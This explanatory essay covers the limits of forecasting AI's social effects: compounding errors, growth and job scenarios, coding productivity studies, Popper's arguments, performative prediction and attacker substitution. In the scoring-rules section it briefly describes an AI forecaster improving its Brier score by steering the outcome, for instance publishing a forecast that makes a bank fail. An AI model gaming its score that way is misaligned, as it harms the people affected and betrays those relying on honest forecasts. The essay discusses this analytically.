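A forecast of social change often multiplies several estimates, such as the share of work AI can do, the share of firms that adopt it, how much each firm gains, how much of that gain remains after legal limits, and how much lower prices increase demand. Suppose the true value of each of these five usually lies between half and twice its estimate.

If all five were too high by a factor of 2, the result would be too high by a factor of 32 (2 multiplied by itself five times). Independent errors usually do less damage because some are too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying numbers becomes adding them, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of how many there are. The typical error in the product is therefore a factor of

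$$2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$$

A forecast that AI will add 2% to the economy would then mean something like 0.4% to 9.4%.

Errors are often not independent. Someone who overestimates how much work AI can do may also overestimate how many firms will want it, perhaps because both estimates come from watching the same impressive demonstrations. If the correlation between each pair of errors is r, the typical factor becomes

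$$2^{\sqrt{5 + 20r}}$$

With a correlation of 0.25, that is about 9. With 0.5 it is about 15, and with 1 it is the full 32.

Two influential forecasts from 2024 show something similar with real numbers. Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out what each put into it:

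| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of the work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but Aghion and Bunel chose the higher figure for every input, so the results differ by a factor of ten. If the differences had been the same sizes but in random directions, the results would typically have differed by about a factor of four.

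### Forecasts of growth and jobs

The newest detailed figures come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Anthropic's research institute published in September. It compares three paths for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. Some of the figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

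| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, yet nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. In all other occupations they are 34% higher, because demand for that work grows with the economy.

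In explosive-growth models, AI does research and produces goods, and the extra output pays for more AI to do more of both, so growth keeps accelerating. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on how AI could raise the world's growth rate about tenfold. In some theoretical models, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible but shows how strong the assumed feedback is.

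What separates these models from the cautious forecasts is whether work that only people can do continues to hold back everything else. Suppose each product needs fixed amounts of different kinds of work, AI makes some of that work free and instant, and everyone it displaces moves to the rest. If s is the share of work that AI takes over, output can rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

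| Share of work AI takes over | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour |

A forecaster who expects AI to do 99% of all work and one who expects it to do 100% agree almost completely about its abilities, but only the first thinks human labour will limit growth. Energy, materials and land could limit growth in either case.

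Real economies are more flexible than this, since people can often use more of a cheap input and less of an expensive one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, scarce kinds of work limit how much the other kinds can add to output, and lower values make the limit tighter. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, but published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

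They also assume that research still needs physical work, such as running experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. So even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to new discoveries raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They acknowledge that this estimate is probably too low, because their model leaves out some of the feedback that drives explosive growth. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

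Better forecasts of AI's abilities wouldn't settle the disagreement about its economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. They found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. They cite typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so even people who expected much better AI thought it would add less than a percentage point to annual growth.

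Forecasts for jobs vary at least as much. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes views in which AI hollows out jobs, gradually reshapes them or creates new ones, and adds that it could do all of these at once. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), written for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. Only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining.

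Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers move into other jobs. If office workers find other jobs within weeks, AI could eliminate many positions without raising unemployment much. But if a software engineer needs two years to become an electrician, the same technology could cause a crisis. Korinek and colleagues' model includes the difficulty of switching occupations, but assumes that workers who switch immediately earn the going wage in their new occupation. It also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing others to lose their jobs. For both reasons, the extreme scenario may understate the harm to workers.

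### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for AI's effects because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It followed three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

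They compared each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using control cases from a year earlier reduced the risk that the comparison group was also secretly using AI. For developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, the estimated effects were:

| Stage of the work | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
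| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, half the figure in the scenarios for the whole economy. At that level, even unlimited free code would produce only a limited increase in finished software.

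The effect shrinks again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps rose in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data can't show whether this is because many of the extra apps were poor or because people need time to discover good ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton found a similar obstacle inside companies. They examined 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This makes it less likely that the GitHub result only reflects how hobbyists or open-source volunteers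 work.

Neither study shows that AI is useless to software companies. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly, and their release figures omit most software that companies write for themselves. One release may also contain far more improvements than another. But a forecaster who treated the rise in coding activity as a rise in finished software would have overestimated the increase sixfold.

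### The missing office jobs

The American job figures are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. They count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with 33.4 million if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

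The researchers found that employers were hiring less rather than laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but almost unchanged across the whole economy. We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over the routine tasks that employers used to give beginners.

But AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates, which make expansion more expensive, and the end of a huge hiring boom during the pandemic. If companies hired several years' worth of staff in 2021, they may need few new ones even without AI. The timing also casts doubt on the AI explanation. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the decline began long before AI advances threatened more widespread job losses.

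The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the trend line. The gap is about 4.5% of the expected total, so if the old trend has overstated annual growth by roughly 0.7 percentage points since 2019, no jobs are missing. Even if other causes started the decline, AI could now be prolonging it, so it would also be wrong to assume that AI accounts for none of the gap.

Axios reports that these sectors kept growing while they cut jobs, which means each worker was producing more. AI could cause that, but so could companies cutting workers they hadn't needed. In *Frozen job ladder*, economists at the Canadian bank RBC think it is too early to blame AI for a lasting break, because productivity across the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.8% in their latest quarter, compared with more than 3% a year when computers and the internet were spreading.

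Weak national figures don't rule out large effects later. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, the paths diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today an economy on the extreme path would look much like one on the modest path. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times could separate AI's effect from that of interest rates, which change for all the firms at once.

### Can AI remove the obstacles to its own use?

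Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, took a similar view and counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

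Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials and approval. If AI made the research instantaneous, the total would fall only from ten years to seven. But if AI and new rules also halved the time for trials and approval, it would fall to three and a half years. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask how such obstacles could change, and they criticise both those who treat them as fixed and those who ignore them.

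People who expect faster change reply that AI could do much of the work of adopting AI. An assistant could choose a tool for a company, install it, transfer the company's records and teach its staff to use it. Forethought points out that assistants can make switching between systems cheaper, and that AI can spread through platforms people already use, as spam filters did when email providers built them in.

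Some earlier technologies were adopted quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on future technology notes that Google's original search method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a new method for predicting which links people would click could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. AI companies can likewise update a model overnight for everyone who already uses it. Many start-ups have also built products for models that don't exist yet, so that they can use a better one as soon as it appears.

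Still, updating the software on an accountant's computer doesn't change how the accountant works. The coding study partly tests whether better AI leads to more finished software, because it covers several generations of AI. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by about 10%, while all the tools together raised them by 180% and 30%. Better AI led to more finished software, as the optimists would predict, but the effect on releases tripled while the effect on commits grew four and a half times. Newer agents also help at later stages than autocomplete did. The researchers expect improved AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

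The effect of more capable AI depends largely on which obstacles to its use remain. Some are cognitive work, such as reviewing code, learning a new system or filling in an application for approval, which better AI could do or shorten. Measuring whether patients survive for five years takes five years however capable the AI is, though a good simulation might persuade a regulator to accept other evidence. And when people resist a technology because they would lose their jobs or authority, a more capable version may give them more reason to resist.

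Competition will overcome some of that resistance. A law firm that refuses to use AI may lose clients to one that does, but litigants can't simply choose another court, so courts can stay slow for much longer. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Reorganising a hospital is closer to an open-ended task, since nobody can quickly check whether a new arrangement will work. If AI closes that gap, the case for slow change will weaken.

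Different parts of society will probably change at different speeds, and the order matters. Forethought gives the example of AI changing how people find information and make decisions before it replaces much of their work. Voters and officials would then have much better advice than they have today when large job losses came, or they would have systems that mislead them. If the job losses came first, they would have to respond with the institutions they have now.

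## Are some social changes unpredictable in principle?

A change is unpredictable in principle if no amount of data, skill or computing power would let anyone predict it. Philosophers and economists have given several reasons to think that some social changes are like this. People can't know future discoveries in advance, a forecast can alter what it predicts, tiny causes can have large effects, and nobody can give a probability to something they haven't thought of. Each of these arguments rules out some predictions, though fewer than it first appears to.

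### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Karl Popper wanted to refute what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws which let people foretell its course. Marxism was his main example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
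2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by pointing out that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who could have explained a chain reaction a month earlier would already have discovered it.

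Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them now, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right, but the students might still know every answer on the exam. The article accepts from experience that history will probably bring many surprises, but Popper claimed to have proved this by logic.

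People can also foresee a discovery without being able to make it. Some predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one, and H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. The experts who forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 didn't need to know the proof to make a forecast that could be tested.

Popper's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of a discovery's content than against forecasts of its timing, and the content can matter a great deal. Someone in 1914 might have guessed that atomic bombs would exist by mid-century, but not that they would be so hard to make that only a few states would have them.

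Popper thought some social prediction was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

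A forecaster can accept all of this and still use trends, by estimating how long those conditions will last. Tetlock's nuclear specialists, whose 25-year forecasts were often right, seem to have done something similar.

Popper's argument also applies to AI that makes discoveries itself, since he thought that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results. A faster machine might work out what a slower one will find, but it would then have made the discovery first, and nobody would know what the faster machine would find next.

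AI could make the problem more pressing by speeding up discovery. If AI made science four times as fast, a ten-year forecast would have to allow for as much new knowledge as forty years used to produce. The overall pace might still be measurable. For example, METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models without knowing what the next model would discover.

### What a forecast of transformation assumes about history

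Many forecasts of transformative AI depend on trends continuing. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history and technological change in general, and much less about AI itself. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Both sides have to answer three questions, whether or not they realise it:

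- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady pace or slow down?

Fisher and Severini think science can't prove any of the answers. Calling the transformation inevitable requires certainty about all three, so that claim is harder to defend than calling it likely.

Past predictions of accelerating progress give good reasons for caution. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal extraction was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but thinks that a new,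 steeper curve then takes over.

One of Kurzweil's main critics, Theodore Modis, thinks technological progress as a whole will level off too. But forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to stop growing at about 72% of the population. When Fisher and Severini wrote, internet use was around 92% in the United States and still rising.

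The two sides can look at the same data and disagree because early data provide very little evidence of where a technology's ceiling is, or whether it has one. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 5% of its ceiling, the technology still grows 95% as fast as it would with no ceiling.

The question about the pace of innovation looks easier to test than Fisher and Severini suggest. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years because new ideas become harder to find. To keep discoveries coming at the same rate, research effort must double over the same period, or grow by about 5.5% a year. If AI adds research effort faster than that, and nothing else holds research back, innovation will speed up. Economists can measure whether this is happening, but not how long it will last.

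Short-term forecasts also require less proof. Someone who predicts large changes by 2030 doesn't have to show that progress has followed one pattern since the Big Bang, as Kurzweil tries to do. Whether the machines are truly intelligent doesn't matter much either, because an AI system can take over a programmer's work either way.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road. Drivers switch to that road and fill it, which makes the forecast wrong. A prediction can also help make itself true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

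In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster could try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, found a way out. Herbert Simon, whose forecasts about AI turned out so badly, reached the same result that year for election forecasts. Let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let R(p) be the actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if

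$$R(p) = p$$

The curve R can be drawn in a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the actual probability up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point is correct even though everybody has read it.

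Suppose a town has a 40% risk of serious flood damage if nobody warns it, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads people to take precautions that cut the risk by 0.6 points:

$$R(p) = 0.4 - 0.6p$$

The correct forecast is 25%, because a warning of 25% cuts the risk by 15 points, from 40% to 25%. Morgenstern's endless series of adjustments is not a problem here, because each adjustment brings the forecast closer to 25%. A forecaster who starts at 40% and keeps correcting for the public's reaction would move to 16%, then 30.4%, 21.8% and 26.9%.

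Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but to find it, a forecaster must know how people will react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports another objection to the theorem, that people's reactions are rarely continuous.

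### A case where no public forecast can be right

Many reactions do involve a jump, because governments often have to choose between acting and not acting. Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 40%, but a published forecast above 20% makes the government start a vaccination campaign, which cuts the risk to 5%.

| Published forecast | Government's response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | None | 40% |
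| More than 20% | Vaccination campaign | 5% |

Any published forecast of 20% or less will be too low, and any above 20% will be too high, so none can be correct, even if the forecaster knows everything about the disease and the government.

But the forecaster can publish two probabilities, 40% without the campaign and 5% with it. Both are correct whatever the government does. These are conditional predictions, the kind Popper considered normal in science. The example shows that a forecaster sometimes can't publish a single correct probability, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can foresee what will happen.

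The impossibility also depends on the government's response being certain. Suppose instead that its chance of acting rises steadily from 0% at a forecast of 10% to 100% at a forecast of 30%. A forecast of about 20.9% would then be correct, because the government would have about a 55% chance of acting, and the risks with and without action, weighted by their chances, would average about 20.9%.

Scoring can also reward a forecaster for changing the outcome. In the original example, a forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.28, while a forecast of 21% has one of about 0.07 (lower is better). The 21% forecast is wrong by 16 points, but it scores well because it triggers the campaign, which makes an epidemic very unlikely. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the same incentive for an AI forecaster, which can improve its score by making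 the outcome more predictable.

The incentive protects people in this case, but it could also hurt them. For example, a bank might have a 40% chance of failing, but any published forecast above 20% would cause a panic and make failure certain. A forecaster could then get a perfect score by publishing 100%, which would cause the bank to fail.

### When repeated forecasts settle down

Computer scientists returned to the problem because companies use models to make decisions about people, then retrain the models on the results. In a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) define a model as stable if retraining it on the data it helped to create would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

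$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is how strongly the data change when the model changes. γ is how sharply the model's loss, its measure of error, rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how much a change in the model or the data can alter the slope of the loss. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal. The condition is then that changing the forecast by one point changes the actual risk by less than one point.

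The flood forecast meets this condition because each extra point in the forecast changes the risk by only 0.6 points, so the error shrinks by 40% with every revision. The epidemic forecast with the gradual government response does not meet it, because each extra point in a forecast between 10% and 30% cuts the risk by 1.75 points. A correct forecast exists at 20.9%, but a forecaster who keeps publishing the latest observed risk will overshoot by more each time and end up alternating between 40% and 5%.

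Perdomo and colleagues show that without such conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Their result concerns cases where reactions are fixed, so the same model always produces the same data. A society that learns from earlier forecasts may react less consistently. For example, people who have lived through several false alarms may ignore the next warning.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily a good one either. Suppose a bank predicts that 30% of a group of borrowers will default and charges them a high interest rate. The high payments push 30% of them into default, which seems to confirm the forecast. If the bank had predicted 10% and charged less, perhaps only 10% would have defaulted. Either forecast would then come true, and the bank couldn't tell from data collected at one rate how many borrowers would have defaulted at the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to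 echo chambers for this reason.

When several forecasts could come true, publishing one partly means choosing what will happen. Even if a bank knows all the facts about its borrowers, which forecast it should make also depends on what the bank wants.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, adds a surprising result. As long as outcomes stay within fixed limits, forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, even if people's reactions jump. They may have to choose at random between different forecasts. In the original epidemic example, a forecaster could publish 20% three times in seven and a tiny amount more than 20% the other four times. On average, an epidemic would then follow 20% of the time:

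$$\frac{3}{7} \times 40\% + \frac{4}{7} \times 5\% = 20\%$$

The forecasts would look calibrated to anyone who rounded them to the nearest percentage point, but they would be nearly useless, because the public would hear "20%" whether the risk was 40% or 5%. Their expected Brier score would be 0.16, far worse than the 0.07 from always publishing slightly more than 20%. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very strict calibration tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

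### Moore's law

Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips is the best-known forecast that may have helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

Moore's law became a target as well as a forecast. From the 1990s, the chip industry published shared road maps of what each kind of supplier would have to achieve to keep up. A company that made chip-printing machines could invest in the next generation because it expected chip makers to be ready for it. Any chip maker that wanted to slow down had to assume that its competitors would keep to the schedule.

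Belief in Moore's forecast can't fully explain why the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The doubling also had to be physically possible, and progress slowed when chip makers found it harder to shrink components further. Forecasts of commercial fusion power have attracted money for decades but repeatedly failed to come true on time. Nobody knows how much difference Moore's article made, because the history of computing can't be rerun without it.

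Fisher and Severini think belief in human-level AI could work in a similar way. If companies and states expect whoever builds it first to gain an enormous advantage, each has a reason to spend heavily before its rivals do. They conclude that if such AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was inevitable.

This kind of reflexivity can make the future easier to predict, because a forecaster who knows that powerful people believe a prediction has more reason to expect it to come true. But the forecaster also has to predict how long they will keep believing it, and investors could move their money elsewhere after a few disappointing years.

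### Small causes with large effects

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run matched the earlier one for a while and then became completely different.

In systems like this, small errors grow exponentially, so even much better measurements extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose an error doubles every two days. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so measurements a thousand times more accurate add only about 20 days to the forecast.

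History seems to contain similar accidents. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. The First World War began within weeks. No forecaster could have predicted the wrong turn. But Europe's great powers already had rival alliances and large armies, so many historians think another crisis could have started a similar war. The accident may have determined when war began without changing the underlying danger.

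Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2051, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. An insurer can't say which drivers will crash next year but can estimate how many will. Such predictions are most reliable when there are many separate events and none has much influence over the rest. They work badly for coups, because one commander's choice can change what every other commander does.

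Path dependence is a related problem, in which early events affect which later events are possible or likely. A standard mathematical example begins with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The colours could stand for two rival products, and each added ball for a new customer who copies an earlier one.

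The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A forecaster who knew the rules perfectly would still have no idea at that point which product will win. The final share becomes easier to predict after many draws. If the urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones after 98 draws, there is about a 95% chance that the final share of red will lie between 61% and 79%.

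In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest each belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for the others almost any result was possible.

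The experiment repeated the same process eight times, which historians can't do with real events. Its results suggest that social influence makes success harder to predict, but not random. Quality still set limits on how a song would do, so a forecaster could reasonably have said that a mediocre song would probably fail, but not which of several good songs would come first.

### Sunstein's case against AI prediction

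The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that better AI won't overcome some of these limits. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he says that no person or machine could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than true randomness. Similarly, physics determines how a coin will land, but an AI system would need extremely precise information about the flip to predict the result.

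The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes Sunstein's reasoning in more detail. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who opposed central planning partly because he thought no planner could gather the information it would need. Hayek also claimed that in a sufficiently complex system, no one can understand why things happened or predict what will happen next. Sunstein thinks this applies to AI because a huge number of interacting causes shape people's lives.

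Sunstein's evidence includes a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of unusually detailed data, but Sunstein says that their models did "only slightly better" than chance. This shows that even detailed data can be far from enough, but it doesn't rule out that other data would be enough. A government that reads people's messages and tracks their movements, for example, would know things that those researchers didn't.

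Pilditch gives a reason to think that computing power won't solve the problem either. The number of combinations a forecaster might have to consider grows exponentially with the number of factors. Forty yes-or-no factors can combine in about a trillion ways, and 300 can combine in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Doubling a computer's speed lets it check every combination for only one more factor in the same amount of time. In practice, a forecaster can ignore most combinations, but has to know which ones are safe to ignore.

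Sunstein concedes that an AI system that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events, and that one with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities when it can't predict the outcome. He also accepts that these ranges may narrow as AI improves, and insists only that for some questions they will never narrow much.

This makes his examples less damaging than they sound. A forecaster who gave Obama a 5% chance in 2006 wouldn't have predicted his victory, but might still have given a good forecast. If the forecaster gave many candidates a 5% chance and one in twenty won, those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. AI forecasters are already about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions a few months ahead. Pilditch notes that AI may never reason perfectly under uncertainty, but can still do better than people.

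In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI often judges better than people do but will never predict everything. Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not* reports that he lists revolutions among the things people shouldn't ask AI to predict. Revolutions are hard to predict partly because each person's willingness to protest depends on how many others they expect to join. A small early crowd can therefore grow quickly or go home, and a public forecast of revolution could affect which happens.

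### Outcomes nobody has listed

Forecasters can't assign probabilities to unknown unknowns, because they can't list outcomes they haven't thought of. If the probabilities of the listed outcomes add up to 100%, the forecaster has in effect treated every other outcome as impossible. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities, no amount of evidence can then raise a missing outcome's probability above zero.

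A forecaster can allow for unforeseen outcomes by reserving some probability for "something else". For example, if three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, reserving 10% reduces them to 45%, 27% and 18%. If later evidence fits none of the three, the forecaster can raise the probability of "something else" and look for what it might be.

Past surprises can help to set the size of the reserve. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for a similar problem during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of an entirely new kind as

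$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}$$

If a government reviewed 50 past emergencies and found eight kinds that had each occurred only once, it could estimate the chance that the next emergency will be of a new kind as 8 in 50, or 16%. The reasoning is that if many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably others that haven't occurred yet.

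The method assumes that future emergencies will come from the same source as past ones, which is doubtful if AI is creating new kinds of danger. The answer also depends on how officials sort the cases. If they count all cyberattacks as one kind, they will find fewer new kinds than if they separate attacks on hospitals from attacks on banks. The 16% also doesn't measure how serious the new emergency would be, which could range from a brief nuisance to a catastrophe.

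Many developments that surprised some people were known to others. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes several that its writer failed to foresee but thinks were foreseeable. One was that people would stay at home during the Covid pandemic even without a lockdown, because they could see the hospitals filling up. The writer missed this and so expected lockdowns to make a bigger difference between countries than they did. Another was that companies would connect increasingly general AI systems to the internet as ordinary products. In early discussions of AI risk, people had put much effort into whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer.

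One reader replied that publications from 2015 and 2018 had already discussed the financial incentives to keep deploying more capable AI. Another said they owned the book containing one of these discussions but had never seen the chapter. The possibility was an unknown unknown for that reader, but a better search could have revealed it.

The post suggests checking whether the parts of a forecast make sense together. A forecast in which hospitals overflow while restaurants stay full should look suspicious, because it leaves out how frightened people behave. One commenter calls this mistake "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will react to a danger they can see. Such checks can reveal possibilities the forecaster neglected, but they can't show that none remain.

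## Why is malign use especially hard to forecast?

Any forecast about society has to allow for how people will react. With malign use, some of those people keep their plans secret and try to do what nobody expects. The worst attacks are also very rare, so forecasters get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

### A good defence can move the attack

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may switch to another target when the first one becomes better protected. In 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

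Suppose a gang earns $1 million from an average attack on a hospital and would earn $600,000 from one on a school district, so it attacks hospitals. If hospitals then learn to stop half of all attacks, each attempt earns an average of only $500,000, and the gang switches to schools. A forecaster who expected the gang to keep attacking hospitals would predict that losses would halve. Losses fall by only 40%, and schools, which had no attacks in last year's data, suffer all the remaining losses.

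Attackers can study a defence before they act. For example, they can buy antivirus software and compare its updates to learn what it still misses (Brundage, Avin et al., *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

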